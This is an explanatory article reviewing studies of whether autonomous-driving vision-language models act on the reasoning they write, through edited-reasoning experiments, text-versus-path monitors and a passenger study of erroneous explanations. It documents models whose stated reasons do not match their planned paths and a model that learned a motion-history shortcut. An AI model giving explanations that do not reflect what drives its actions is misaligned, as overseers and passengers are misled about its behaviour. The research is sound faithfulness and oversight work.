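Removing the reasoning made no visible difference, and neither did removing both the reasoning and the images. Removing the numbers but keeping the images and reasoning lowered the model's open-loop score by 38 points. A second base model, LLaVA-1.6, also did as well without images and reasoning as with them.

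### The shortcut

This is an example of shortcut learning, in which a network performs well by using a cue that happens to correlate with the right answer, instead of the information its designers meant it to use. Cars rarely change their motion abruptly, so a car's motion over the last three seconds predicts the next three quite well.

In one published sample, the car's recent speeds are enough to predict its path approximately. The car is moving forward at 3.71 metres per second. Three seconds ago it was also moving to the right at 1.27 metres per second, but that sideways speed has since fallen to 0.10. If the sideways trend continues and the forward speed stays the same, the car will be 11.1 metres ahead and 1.5 metres to the left after three seconds. The recorded driver ended up 9.8 metres ahead and 1.9 metres to the left, about 1.4 metres from that point. The sample's reasoning sensibly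 cites the road's gentle leftward curve, but simple arithmetic on the speeds predicts the leftward movement without it.

The shortcut also works in harder scenes. On lane changes, the model without images or reasoning scored 92.40 in open loop and the full model scored 92.33, while the model without the numerical inputs scored 27.48. Li, Tian and colleagues report the same problem in *Drive-R1*: driving models rely on motion history and plan well without really understanding the images.

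Part of the collapse without the numbers is to be expected, though, because any competent planner needs to know how fast the car is going, and images from a single moment don't show that. A human driver couldn't plan the next three seconds from them either. Removing the current velocity caused the largest single drop, 25 points. The model's good performance without images is stronger evidence of a shortcut.

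### Making the reasoning and the numbers disagree

Each row of the table describes a separately trained network. A network that never learned to write reasoning may have learned another way to plan, so its score doesn't show what the full model does with its own text. Finding that out requires intervening on a model that has learned to write reasoning.

In one such test, Song and colleagues replaced the driving decision in the reasoning and had the model plan from the altered text. It got an open-loop score of 92.39, compared with 92.56 for the full model with its own reasoning.

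Another test mirrored the motion history but left the images and the current velocity unchanged. If the car had reached its present position from the left, the altered history showed it arriving from the right. In every sample the researchers tested, the reasoning and the plan then contradicted each other. For example, the text would support a left turn, consistent with the images, while the path turned right, consistent with the false history. The paper doesn't report the number of samples, but this is its most direct evidence, because the same network had to produce both the text and the path from conflicting inputs.

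The researchers also added a false sideways velocity equal to a tenth of the car's speed. At 10 metres per second, this would carry the car three metres sideways in three seconds, so some change in the plan is reasonable. But the first version of the paper reports that the end of the plan moved by about 8.7 metres, more than two lanes. In one scene, the car was waiting at a red light and the reasoning correctly had it stay there, but the planned path swerved.

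### What reinforcement learning was asked to repair

Song and colleagues then used reinforcement learning on 1,000 further samples, rewarding accurate positions, accurate velocities and the required output format. The full model's open-loop score fell from 92.56 to 92.25. The untrained base model, given the same reinforcement learning directly, scored 77.84 with the numbers and 27.84 without them, and the latter score was lower than before training.

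They then added a reward for mentioning the relevant traffic lights, signs and nearby road users. The models learned to mention more than 70% of them on average, but a false sideways velocity still made their paths veer far off course.

The paper goes too far in treating these failures as a sign that the disconnect is fundamental to current training. None of the rewards compared the text with the path, so a model could earn all of them by describing the scene well and extrapolating its motion. NVIDIA's consistency reward, which does compare them, made text and path agree more often.

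### Is the reasoning a by-product?

Song and colleagues conclude that the reasoning is a by-product of training and not a cause of the plan. They call this the Reasoning-Planning Decoupling Hypothesis. Their results make the hypothesis plausible, but the scores can't establish it.

The open-loop score is lenient because it consists of pass-or-fail checks, and a three-second plan counts as a miss only if some point on it lies more than six metres from where the recorded driver was. Suppose the model's decision is replaced with "slow down", and the model brakes at one metre per second squared. After three seconds the car is 4.5 metres behind where it would have been. If the original plan matched the recorded drive, the new one would still get full marks. The score of 92.39 therefore doesn't show that the new decision had no effect on the path. Showing that requires measuring the distance between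 the two paths, as Manalu and colleagues do.

The closed-loop test has a different weakness. The other road users repeat their recorded movements and don't react to the car, so a car that drives much as the recorded driver did will fit the gaps that the traffic left for that driver. Also, none of the score's eight components, which include collisions, progress and comfort, directly penalizes running a red light. Song and colleagues regard the blind model's success as a sign that the tests are weak. A test that a model can pass without seeing the road is also unlikely to reveal any benefit from reasoning about the road.

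Their measurements of attention are mixed too. They examined the model that had gone through reinforcement learning and added up the attention that each part of its output gave to what came before:

| Attention in the final layer to | While writing the reasoning | While planning the path |
|---|---|---|
| Images | 11.5% | 1.8% |
| Motion, velocity and navigation | 10.4% | 27.0% |
| The reasoning | – | 19.4% |

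The images clearly matter more to the reasoning than to the path, which fits the contradictions in the mirrored-history test. But about a fifth of the attention during planning still goes to the reasoning, and in the middle layers the reasoning gets more than the numbers (21.1% versus 17.9%). Although attention is only weak evidence of influence, these shares hardly support the paper's description, "almost entirely disconnected".

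The evidence supports a narrower conclusion. These models don't need their reasoning to do well on these tests, and when the motion history and the reasoning point in opposite directions, the path follows the history. The reasoning could still shift the path when nothing contradicts it. (Good reasoning and good planning also seem to be separate skills. Across 13 models, Chembu, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *CausalDriveBench*, found a correlation of only −0.1 between accuracy on questions about causes in a scene and path error.)

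### A model that does follow its text

Lin, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found a much stronger influence in *Where Do Embodied Decisions Come From?*, a study from the Chinese car maker Li Auto. They trained a seven-billion-parameter model on two tasks, using the company's recordings of real drives, and tested it open loop. In the first task, the car is in an underground car park and has to choose a turn, for example to find the exit. In the second, it plans five points of a path towards a target, such as a parked silver SUV.

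The model normally writes its reasoning and then its decision. The researchers replaced the reasoning with the same passage for every scene in a task, leaving the images and the network unchanged. For the car park, the passage described an exit sign pointing right and concluded that the car should turn right. In a second test, they kept the model's own reasoning but reversed its directions, so "turn left" became "turn right". They scored turns by F1, which combines the share of the model's choices that are correct with the share of correct choices that it finds.

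| Reasoning before the decision | Turns (F1) | Path (ADE) |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own | 72.14% | 1.83 m |
| One fixed passage | 11.84% | 2.00 m |
| The model's own, directions reversed | 16.80% | 1.88 m |

The text clearly affects the driving, at least for turns. But the second test doesn't rule out simple copying, since a model that merely copied the last direction in the text would fail in the same way. Lin and colleagues argue that the test does rule it out, because most of the text still fits the scene. In their own example, however, the altered text still mentions a sign pointing left to the lift but concludes that the car should turn right. A model that relied on the reason would have turned left. The test therefore shows that the stated decision controls the turn, but not that the stated reason does.

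The effect on the path looks far smaller, as the fixed passage added only 17 centimetres of error. But that figure is the change in the plan's distance from the recorded path, and the plan itself may have moved further.

A second measure shows the same contrast between the tasks. The researchers replaced the reasoning z with meaningless filler z̃ of the same length and calculated

c = log π(a | o, z) − log π(a | o, z̃)

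where o is the observation and a the correct action. If the text makes no difference, c is zero. It averaged 1.81 for turns and 0.09 for paths. With natural logarithms, this means that the text typically made the correct turn about six times as probable, but the correct path only about 9% more probable.

Differences between the tasks may explain much of the disagreement with DriveMind. The car-park reasoning ends with a turn, and the answer is the same turn, so the model can easily copy it. When the answer is a path, a sentence such as "steer toward the right-front" leaves most of the coordinates open, and the model has to get them from elsewhere. The published prompts for Li Auto's tasks also contain no motion history, so the shortcut that DriveMind's models learned was not available.

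Following the text didn't make the model better at its task. A version trained without reasoning scored 73.49% on turns, slightly higher than the 72.14% for the version trained with it. Reasoning helped only when the network had little earlier training on driving, raising its score from 63.73% to 68.89%.

Lin and colleagues got their best score on turns, 74.50%, by training the model to decide first and explain afterwards. A single network trained on both orders scored 74.04% when it decided first and 71.71% when it reasoned first. Learning to write explanations seems to have helped the network detect relevant details, such as signs, even though each explanation came too late to affect the decision. Deciding first also lets a car act without waiting for the explanation. But the explanation is then post hoc, so it can't have led to the action, even though the same network produces both.

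Reasoning first worked better than deciding first once the researchers shortened the training reasons to include only what bore on the decision. When the model wrote such reasons before acting, its path error fell to 1.74 metres, compared with 1.80 when it decided first. DriveMind's reasons describe the scene at length, with paragraphs on the weather and on vehicles that pose no threat, so they may have contained little that its models could use.

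### Facts that can veto a path

Engineers can build a planner in which words have a defined effect, rather than test whether a network uses its own words. *Seeing Is Not Steering* (Jain, Mahindrakar and colleagues, 2026) starts with an existing planner, Drive-JEPA, and keeps its network frozen. Drive-JEPA proposes 32 paths from camera images and picks the one it scores highest. A separate vision-language model lists facts about the same scene, such as the colour of the traffic light, the distance to the stop line and how far the road ahead is clear.

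A program then removes every path that contradicts a fact, such as one that crosses the stop line at a red light. The planner picks the best remaining path, or keeps its original choice if none are left. Whenever this check changes the path, the system can report which fact was responsible. This explanation is faithful by design, but it covers only why the original path was removed, not why the planner preferred one of the remaining paths.

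The main test, navhard, combines real recorded scenes with simulated continuations. The score, out of 100, covers safety, progress and comfort. The fact check raised it from 41.2 to 43.6. To test whether the facts caused the gain, the researchers ran two controls. One used facts from a different scene. The other used no facts and switched to the planner's next-best path in the same frames where the fact check had changed the path. The table gives the fact check's lead in points, with 95% intervals, and repeats the comparison with exact facts taken from maps and annotations.

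| Compared with | Model's facts | Exact facts |
|---|---|---|
| No fact check | 2.4 (0.1 to 4.7) | 4.4 (2.4 to 6.4) |
| Facts from another scene | 3.5 (1.0 to 5.9) | 4.4 (2.4 to 6.5) |
| Next-best path, no facts | 2.0 (−0.1 to 4.2) | 3.6 (1.7 to 5.6) |

The last row is the hardest test, because the planner's first choice may be so poor in those frames that almost any change helps. Only exact facts clearly passed it. The model's facts were often wrong. It missed about a third of red lights in real scenes, and the stated fact matched the simulator in only 40% of the 1,221 frames that the check changed. So an explanation like "I rejected that path because the light is red" could be a faithful account of the veto even when the light was green.

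More accurate facts did not produce a larger gain either. After further training made the model more accurate about lights, stop lines and distant vehicles, the gain from the check fell from 2.4 points to 1.2. In a stronger version of the system, two additions that did not use the facts raised the score from 41.2 to 51.8. Limiting the car to the stated free distance then raised the score by another 0.3, but lowered it by 2.0 on a larger set of ordinary recorded scenes, because the car sometimes stopped short unnecessarily.

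Jain and colleagues also tried giving the facts to a learned component that re-ranked the 32 paths. It scored 35.5 with the facts and 36.7 without them, a difference that could be due to chance. Yet removing the facts changed its choice in more than a third of frames. The facts strongly influenced which path it picked without detectably improving its score. Equal scores with and without reasoning leave open the same possibility for SimLingo and the DriveMind models.

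## Four tests of whether Alpamayo-1.5 acts on its stated reasons

Scores can't show whether a model's stated reasoning affects its path, so several groups have changed the reasoning and measured how the path changes. Most of them have tested Alpamayo-1.5, the NVIDIA model whose training rewarded agreement between its text and its path. Their conclusions differ widely. Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *VLADriveBench*, call its reasoning "strongly causal". Chembu and colleagues tested it alongside three other models and concluded that the reasoning of driving models is "ornamental". Manalu and colleagues describe the reasoning of the models they tested as "weakly coupled" to the driving. In a fourth test, Foutter and colleagues added hazards to recorded scenes. The model's text responded adequately in 11 of about 65 scenes, and its path did so in 10.

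### A reason to brake on an empty road

Nguyen and colleagues at Uber ran Alpamayo-1.5 in the CARLA simulator. They replaced the sentence it had written and re-ran the larger of its two networks, so that the action expert, which plans the path, used numbers computed from the new sentence. They did not change the images, the car's recent motion or the random values that planning starts from. As a check, they put the model's own sentence back in by the same procedure, and the path was identical to the original.

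The main test used an empty city street and an empty residential road. At each moment, the researchers compared the planned path after the model's own sentence with the planned path after a substitute, such as "Stop for the stationary car in the lane". The table shows how much the substitute changed the planned travel distance over the next two seconds.

| Substitute reason | City street | Cohen's d | Residential road | Cohen's d |
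|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerate, the road is clear | +0.08 m | +0.60 | +0.23 m | +0.69 |
| Stop for a pedestrian | −0.35 m | −0.98 | −0.33 m | −0.97 |
| Stop for a stationary car | −0.39 m | −1.04 | −0.33 m | −0.93 |

The test had no paraphrase control. But reasons to stop shortened the path and a reason to accelerate lengthened it, which a change of wording alone would not explain, so the meaning of the sentence evidently affected the path.

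Cohen's d is a standard way to express the size of an effect. For paired measurements like these, it is the average change divided by the standard deviation of the changes:

d = mean change / standard deviation of the changes

A d of −1 means that the average shortening was as large as the typical variation in the shortening from one moment to the next. Researchers usually call anything beyond 0.8 a large effect. But d measures how consistent a change is, so even a tiny change can have a large d. The same two reasons to stop shortened the older Alpamayo-R1's path by only 4 and 7 centimetres, yet the d values were −0.85 and −1.08. Nguyen and colleagues calculated these two values from the averages of whole runs, which vary less than single moments do. The two models have similar d values, but Alpamayo-1.5's path moved six to eight times as far.

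A shift of 0.39 metres is still small for a car that is supposed to stop. If the extra braking is steady, the distance lost after t seconds is

Δx = ½ · a · t²

so losing 0.39 metres in two seconds takes a deceleration a of about 0.2 metres per second squared. Comfortable braking is ten times that or more. The new sentence made the model plan to go slightly slower, when its literal meaning was that the lane was blocked.

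The effect was much larger in closed loop, where the substitute sentence replaced the model's own at every step and the car followed the resulting plans. After 5.9 seconds, the car was 15 metres behind its normal position with the pedestrian sentence and 20 metres behind with the stationary-car sentence. Steady extra braking of 0.2 metres per second squared would have left it only about three metres behind, so the effect must have grown over time. This is probably because the model also takes the car's recent motion as input, so once the sentence has slowed the car a little, the next plan continues the trend. DriveMind's models relied on motion history in much the same way.

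The model's own text had a similar effect on the residential road, where the car got stuck in all four runs while the text mentioned speed bumps and animals that didn't exist. When the researchers substituted the sentence about accelerating on a clear road, the car finished the route all four times.

Nguyen and colleagues also ran a few trials in which they placed an obstacle in the simulated road and replaced the car's own text with the false statement that the road was clear. The car had always stopped for these obstacles when it used its own text. Given the false statement, it usually failed to stop for a pedestrian but still stopped every time for a stationary car that filled the lane. The trials are too few to locate a threshold, but they suggest that the text affects the car's behavior more when the obstacle is less prominent in the image.

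Alpamayo-1.5 learned from recordings of real drives, so CARLA's simulated images may be less clear to it than a real street would be. If the unfamiliar images weaken the signal from the cameras, the text gains influence. Nguyen and colleagues therefore treat the sizes of their effects as upper limits, though they expect the direction of the effects to hold on real roads.

### ORION and the shuffled text

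The same study tested ORION, a driving model that did learn from CARLA images. Before it plans, ORION answers three questions, giving a description of the scene, a list of the important objects and an action for the car to take. The network then compresses all of this into a single set of numbers that another component uses to generate the path.

ORION's stated intentions matched its actions best. Nguyen and colleagues checked whether each model's stated intention to speed up, hold its speed or slow down fitted the speed it then aimed for. ORION's agreement was at least 74% in every kind of scene and at every distance from the obstacle or signal. Alpamayo-1.5's fell as low as 13% on the approach to a stopped car. Much of that mismatch was harmless, because the car had braked early and was already crawling while its text still described slowing down.

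The researchers then took a set of answers that ORION had written just before braking and inserted it at every step of another run. ORION's stated decision in those answers was to keep its speed and follow the lane, not to brake. Yet the planned path got shorter at 81.9% of steps, by 0.44 metres on average over three seconds. When the researchers shuffled the words into nonsense, the path got shorter at 81.4% of steps, by 0.43 metres. When they replaced the text with the word "depicts" over and over, the path got shorter by 0.85 metres, nearly twice as much.

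Answers that did contain a reason to brake made ORION drive faster. With an answer that a pedestrian was blocking the lane, it planned slightly longer paths, and in closed loop the car averaged 8.2 metres per second instead of 6.5.

So ORION's words and actions agree because both depend on the same images, and the meaning of the words has little effect on the path. A tester who only compared words with actions would have wrongly ranked ORION as more faithful than Alpamayo-1.5.

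Manalu and colleagues retested ORION on recorded drives and found much the same. Rewriting its decision to say the opposite moved the path no further than a paraphrase did. A cruder negation moved it 0.11 metres further than the paraphrase, but deleting the text (0.18 metres) or replacing it with filler (0.19 metres) had a larger effect. The two groups' agreement on ORION is more convincing because they used different images and edits.

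### Questions about causes, and one green light

Chembu and colleagues started with a different question, whether a driving model can tell what matters in a scene. Their benchmark uses recorded drives in Boston and Singapore and sorts the visible objects by their effect on the car. A green light is "active" if the car is going because of it. A pedestrian waiting beside the crosswalk is "dormant", since one step into the road would make the car react. A parked van well off the car's path is a "distractor". A language model drafted these labels, and human reviewers corrected them in 46% of the scenes.

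The researchers generated 7,285 questions from the labels. One question is whether the car could have kept going without steering if a parked truck had drifted half a lane towards it. Alpamayo-1.5 got 36.9% of the questions right. Guessing would have scored about 46%, and Cosmos-Reason-2, a general-purpose model from the family that Alpamayo-1.5 is built on, scored 70.6%.

The below-chance score is poor evidence of what Alpamayo-1.5 can detect in a scene, since a model that understood nothing should still do about as well as guessing. The score is probably low partly because the model has trouble giving answers in the required form. It was trained to write one short driving reason, and the benchmark counts unreadable answers as wrong. The model also did well, at 66%, on a type of question whose answer is often "no", and Chembu and colleagues attribute such results to a habit of answering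 "no".

They also suggest that NVIDIA's consistency reward caused part of the problem by tying the model's text to the explanations that fit ordinary driving. They present this as a hypothesis, and they compared only three models trained with reinforcement learning, each with a different reward.

Alpamayo-1.5 drove comparatively well, with an average path error over three seconds of 1.31 metres, the fourth best of the 13 models. With only 13 models, the 95% interval for the near-zero correlation between correct answers and path error runs from about −0.6 to +0.5, so a moderate relation in either direction remains possible. A correlation across models also can't show whether any one of them acts on its stated reasons, because a model could follow every sentence it writes and still answer quiz questions badly.

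Another part of the benchmark has the models plan a path in response to an imagined change, such as a pedestrian stepping onto the crosswalk. Alpamayo-1.5's path stayed essentially the same in 34% of 1,000 cases and moved clearly in the right direction in 17%. However, the published prompt has the model write coordinates as text, which is not how it normally plans, and the change appears in the question rather than in the model's own reasoning.

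The verdict "ornamental" comes mainly from a probe that did change the reasoning, in a single recorded scene. The car is accelerating straight through a green light. The researchers replaced each model's text with five incompatible accounts:

- a pedestrian is approaching the crosswalk
- the light has turned red and the car must brake at once
- the car should accelerate
- it should turn left
- it should turn right

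They repeated this with the cameras hidden, the motion history hidden, and both hidden. Alpamayo-1.5's five paths stayed bunched together every time. OpenREAD, another driving model, also ignored the text when it had the images, but its paths spread apart once the cameras were hidden.

The last condition makes the Alpamayo result hard to accept. With no images and no motion history, the replaced text was the main thing left to guide the plan, yet changing it still didn't affect the plan. One possible explanation is that the model had learned to ignore its text completely, but the Uber tests show that it hasn't. Another is that the replacement text never reached the action expert. OpenREAD's result shows that the method worked for OpenREAD, but the two models pass their text to the planner differently. The paper describes no test in which the model's own text was put back in by the same route,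 and it found no text that moved Alpamayo-1.5's path.

Chembu and colleagues also base this result on plotted curves, without giving distances. On a plot of a path tens of metres long, a shift of 0.4 metres would be almost invisible. In the main text they limit the claim to "this scene", which is all the evidence supports, but in the appendix they extend it to current driving models in general.

### Edited reasons on recorded drives

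Manalu and colleagues tested many more scenes, using 349 recorded events from a driving dataset that NVIDIA published. The recordings match the input format the Alpamayo models expect. The researchers edited each model's text in five ways. The table gives the average displacement in metres after subtracting the effect of a paraphrase. The last row gives the full displacement when the researchers blanked the cameras, for scale. AutoVLA is a driving model that writes its reasoning first, then its path as a series of tokens.

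| Change to the input | Alpamayo-1.5 | Alpamayo-R1 | AutoVLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision rewritten by a language model | 0.64 | 0.48 | 0.26 |
| Decision negated with a fixed template | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| Decision copied from another scene | 0.48 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| Text replaced with filler | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.44 |
| Text deleted | 0.01 | 0.22 | 0.67 |
| Cameras blanked | 3.28 | 3.24 | 2.58 |

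AutoVLA needs some text in the usual place, but its meaning matters less. Alpamayo-1.5 is the only one of the three models for which every altered decision had more effect on the path than deletion or filler did, so its path responds to what the text means.

It also responds more than Alpamayo-R1's does, and the Uber researchers found the same in CARLA. Alpamayo-R1 never received NVIDIA's consistency reward, which suggests that the reward at least partly taught Alpamayo-1.5 to act on its words, not just to describe its path more accurately. However, other differences between the models may also have contributed. Manalu and colleagues treat reinforcement learning as the only difference, but Nguyen and colleagues write that Alpamayo-1.5 also has a stronger base model and more training data.

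Most surprisingly, deleting Alpamayo-1.5's reasoning moved its path no further than paraphrasing it did, even though changing the stated decision moved the path by half a metre or more. Both can be true because the text normally repeats what the images already imply. Deleting it therefore removes little information, while a contradiction gives the planner something new to respond to.

Manalu and colleagues call the coupling weak because the largest effect of an altered decision was only 19.46% of the effect of blanking the cameras. This is a harsh comparison because blanking the cameras removes nearly all of the model's information about the road, so no one would expect changing one sentence to have as large an effect.

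A fairer comparison is with the path of a car that followed the new text. A car moving at 10 metres per second that brakes steadily to a halt over the 6.4 seconds of an Alpamayo plan stops 32 metres short of where constant speed would have taken it. On average, the altered decisions moved the end of the plan about two metres more than a paraphrase did. Many of them concerned smaller changes than stopping, and the average may include a few scenes in which the car followed the new text fully. Even so, two metres is far less than we would expect if the car generally followed the new text. The displacement also has no direction, so these figures can't show whether a path moved the way its new text required.

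In the same study, the researchers also took 157 objects that Alpamayo-1.5 had given as reasons, erased each one from the recordings, and had the model write and plan again. Its new text never treated an erased object as still there, which is good evidence that the text depends on the images. However, the planned path did not always follow the new text. In one scene, the model first wrote that it would nudge right because of a stopped truck. With the truck erased, it wrote that it would nudge left because of a vehicle entering from the right, but its path hardly changed. The paper does not report how many such cases there were.

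### Left, right and the bend in the road

Manalu and colleagues' most damaging result came from a test that involved no editing. They took the 155 scenes in which Alpamayo-1.5 wrote that it would go left or right and checked which side its planned path ended on. The two agreed in 71 scenes (46%), about what chance would give. They agreed in 59 of 121 scenes (49%) for Alpamayo-R1, and in 66 of 74 (89%) for AutoVLA, which was tested on recordings from the same dataset.

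The measure reads the side from the sideways position of the path's last point, and the paper describes no correction for the shape of the road. That could matter a lot. On a curve of radius R, a car that simply stays in its lane for a distance L moves sideways, relative to the direction it was facing, by roughly

L² / 2R

A car travelling at 10 metres per second covers 64 metres in a 6.4-second plan, and on a gentle bend with a radius of 500 metres, this takes it about four metres to one side. Alpamayo's stated decisions include nudges within the lane, which may move the car half a metre sideways. If the car nudges left on a road that bends right, it will therefore still finish well to the right, and the test will record a contradiction.

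A nudge can also end before the plan does. If the car moves left around a parked truck and then returns to the middle of its lane, the plan's last point shows no movement to the left.

Yu, Feng and Elbaum (2026) ran into the same difficulty in *Drive the Thoughts* when they built a monitor to detect mismatches between Alpamayo-1.5's text and its path. They found that in raw coordinates, following a curve can look like changing lanes. They collected 150 pairs of texts and paths in scenes reconstructed from real drives, and had four language models look for mismatches. The models' F1 scores were 0.56–0.62 with only raw coordinates, and 0.65–0.82 when they also had the path's position relative to the lane.

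Human annotators found that 74 of the 100 texts that Yu and colleagues considered reliable matched the path, far more than 46%. The 74% doesn't directly correct the 46%, since it covers decisions about speed as well as direction and leaves out texts with false or unsafe content. But it shows that a measure that accounts for the road can give a very different impression of the same model.

AutoVLA's good result doesn't show that the measure works. On a second dataset, AutoVLA's "left" and "right" paths ended a median of seven metres apart, so many were probably turns or lane changes, which are too large for a gentle bend to hide. AutoVLA also received a driving instruction with each scene, and both its words and its path could have followed that instruction.

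Still, the road may not explain everything. Alpamayo-1.5's "left" and "right" paths ended a median of one centimetre apart, and if bends to the left and right roughly cancelled out, even small shifts caused by the words should have been visible. But when bends move the endpoints by several metres, 155 scenes may be too few to reveal a difference of half a metre. A better test would have the model plan twice in the same scene, once with "left" in the text and once with "right". The road would then be the same for both paths, so any sideways gap would come from the words. Manalu and colleagues made edits of this kind, but they report how far the path moved and not in which direction.

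### Similar effects, different verdicts

The two large intervention studies reached opposite-sounding verdicts, yet their measurements are close to each other. The formula for steady braking makes it possible to compare shifts over two seconds with shifts over 6.4 seconds:

| Study | Images | Shift at the end of the period | Equivalent change in acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nguyen and colleagues, reasons to stop on the city street | CARLA | 0.35–0.39 m after 2 s | 0.17–0.20 m/s² |
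| Manalu and colleagues, altered decisions | Recorded drives | 1.65–2.09 m after 6.4 s | 0.08–0.10 m/s² |

The conversion is rough because the second study subtracted the effect of a paraphrase and its shifts include sideways movement. But the effect on recorded drives comes out at about half the effect in CARLA, and Nguyen and colleagues predicted a smaller effect for familiar images. "Strongly causal" and "weakly coupled" describe nearly the same effect. Nguyen and colleagues expressed it as Cohen's d, which is large because the effect is consistent, while Manalu and colleagues divided it by the effect of blinding the car.

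The tests also covered different decisions. The best evidence that Alpamayo-1.5's words affect its driving is about speed, since the Uber substitutes were all about stopping or accelerating. The evidence that they don't is mostly about direction, and comes from the left-or-right comparison and the turns in the single-scene probe. The model's words may influence its speed more than its steering, but none of these studies measured both in the same scenes.

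The tests also differ in variety. Nguyen and colleagues compared 266 planned paths, but all were on the same empty city street. Manalu and colleagues used 349 recorded events, which better support a general conclusion. The green light in the test by Chembu and colleagues hardly supports one.

A newer study, *ReactBench-AD* (Theodoridis, Mohandas and colleagues, 2026), inserted pedestrians and stationary cars into the car's path in 1,045 recorded scenes from the same kind of data as the Alpamayo models' own. Unlike the earlier hazard test, it also showed the object in the past frames. When the object was a pedestrian, Alpamayo-1.5's text usually changed to slowing or stopping and mentioned the pedestrian, but its planned path usually slowed the car too little. Even in the most favourable case, a pedestrian standing two seconds ahead, 62% of the planned paths were unsafe.

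They then swapped the texts between the original and edited versions of each scene. A text about yielding to a pedestrian had little effect when the images showed an empty road. When the pedestrian was visible, the same text produced a safer path than the text from the empty road did. So on recorded images the text does affect the path, though less than the images do. When the text was an instruction to stop immediately, the car still hit the object in most cases.

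The weak braking may stem partly from the training data. Hard braking is rare in recorded driving, so the action expert may not have learned to plan it well, regardless of the text. Theodoridis and colleagues found support for this in another model, ReCogDrive. When they trained only its path planner on edited scenes that required braking, the model went from barely reacting to avoiding many of the collisions. If Alpamayo-1.5 has the same gap, the small responses to "stop" in all these tests partly reflect a planner that rarely brakes hard for any reason.

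The newer Alpamayo 2 described a standing pedestrian as standing in the lane about as often as Alpamayo-1.5 did, in 56% of cases compared with 60%, but braked less in response. By the end of the four-second plan, it had slowed by 7.7 kilometres per hour because of the pedestrian, compared with 13.0 for Alpamayo-1.5.

### When the text is wrong

Nguyen and colleagues point out that connecting the text more closely to the driving carries a risk. The text becomes a more faithful explanation of the car's path, but errors in it can then affect steering and braking. The car that got stuck because of imaginary speed bumps is a mild example, and the one that failed to stop for a pedestrian after reading that the road was clear is a serious one. Such errors would do no harm if the path ignored the text, but then the text wouldn't explain the path.

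Yu and colleagues judged 50 of Alpamayo-1.5's 150 texts unreliable. In 43 of those 50, the text relied on something the images didn't support, such as a vehicle "ahead" that was in the next lane. They had chosen the scenes for variety, so the share in everyday driving may well be lower. But a model that acted on all of these texts would be worse than one that acted only on the true ones, and nothing in Alpamayo-1.5's architecture checks whether the texts are true before they reach the action expert.

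The meaning of ORION's text doesn't affect the path it plans, so the text is useless as an explanation, but it can still disturb the driving. Repeating "depicts" 150 times in each answer shortened the planned path by 3.7 metres and cut the car's average speed almost in half. These results come from Nguyen and colleagues, and they don't really support their claim that ORION is the robust alternative.

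Close coupling between text and path also has a safety benefit that the trade-off doesn't account for. In the scenes with inserted pedestrians, the text was usually right about the need to stop but the path was wrong, so a planner that followed its text more closely would have hit fewer people.

One response is to check the text against the path while the car is driving. In Yu and colleagues' sample, 7 of the 26 paths that contradicted a reliable text were unsafe, compared with 2 of the 74 that matched. A contradiction is therefore a useful warning, though it produces many false alarms. The warning would become less useful as the coupling between text and path improved, because a path that follows a false sentence doesn't contradict it. Catching that error requires a separate check of the sentence against the road.

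The other response, which Nguyen and colleagues suggest, is to keep the text's influence but limit it where safety is at stake. A planner might, for instance, let a sentence slow the car but never cancel braking for an obstacle that the cameras detect. That would guard against a false "road is clear", but the car would sometimes stop for things that aren't there. The explanations would also differ in whether they can affect the driving, since "slowing for the pedestrian" could cause the car to slow, while "continuing because the road is clear" would only describe what the car was doing.

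## What explanations do to passengers in a driving simulator

Passengers can judge a car's explanation only by comparing it with what they see on the road, since they can't change the stated reason and replay the drive to see whether the path changes. In *A transparency paradox?*, Omeiza, Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2025) studied how explanations that expose the car's mistakes affect how safe passengers feel. A car's perception system, which identifies the vehicles, people and signals around it, may mistake a van for a bus without affecting how the car drives. An explanation reveals this mistake only if it is detailed. Engineers and remote operators benefit from knowing about such errors, but the researchers, at the University of Oxford, were not sure that passengers would.

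### Explanations with planted mistakes

The study used the CARLA simulator. To generate explanations, the researchers trained a decision-tree model on annotated drives to predict the car's next action. If the prediction matched what the car did, a program traced the path through the tree and scored how much each fact on it mattered. The scores are SHAP values, a standard measure of a fact's contribution to a prediction:

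φᵢ = (1/N) Σ [f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S)] / n(S)

Here N is the number of facts, and the sum runs over every set S of facts that excludes i. The term f(S) is the model's prediction given only the facts in S, and n(S) is the number of these sets that are the same size as S. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the only facts are a cyclist ahead and a red light. The model predicts a 20% chance of stopping given neither fact, 70% given only the cyclist, 60% given only the light, and 90% given both. The cyclist adds 50 points without the light and 30 with it, so its score is the average, 40 points. By the same calculation, the light's score is 30 points.

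A template turned the highest-scoring facts into a sentence such as "Stopping because cyclist stopped on my lane." When the tree predicted the wrong action, handwritten rules chose the reason from the simulator's records. The tree was therefore a surrogate model, and its explanations were post hoc.

The researchers then edited the sentences, adjusted their timing and inserted the mistakes, using published error rates for systems that recognise vehicles and traffic lights. Only the explanations contained mistakes, while the car itself obeyed the traffic rules and avoided collisions on every ride.

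Thirty-nine people wearing virtual-reality headsets took three rides each, in varying order, and heard the explanations spoken aloud:

- **Vague:** every traffic light was a "traffic sign", every pedestrian a "road user" and everything else that moved a "vehicle", even a bicycle. These words were too general to reveal a mistake.
- **Detailed, few errors:** one of the 22 explanations was wrong, because it called a car a van.
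- **Detailed, many errors:** 12 of the 24 explanations were wrong. For example, the car moved off at a green light and the passenger heard that the light was switched off.

### What the passengers reported

After each ride, participants rated how safe and anxious they had felt, and whether they had wanted to take over, which the simulator did not allow. They could also press a button on the steering wheel whenever the driving or an explanation made them feel confused, anxious or unsafe. The table gives averages, with ratings on a seven-point scale. The p-values come from Friedman tests, which compare how each person's three rides ranked. A low p-value means chance alone would rarely produce differences this large.

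| Measure | Vague | Detailed, few errors | Detailed, many errors | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived safety | 4.89 | 4.93 | 3.86 | 0.017 |
| Anxiety | 2.81 | 2.79 | 3.93 | 0.001 |
| Wish to take over | 2.79 | 3.31 | 3.87 | 0.044 |
| Button presses | 2.26 | 1.64 | 4.90 | < 0.001 |

Passengers felt almost equally safe and equally anxious on the ride with vague explanations and the ride with detailed explanations and few errors, although Omeiza and colleagues had expected them to feel safest with vague explanations. Frequent errors made passengers significantly more anxious than they were on the vague ride (p = 0.003) or the ride with few errors (p = 0.01). Passengers also felt significantly less safe with frequent errors than with few, but not significantly less safe than on the vague ride.

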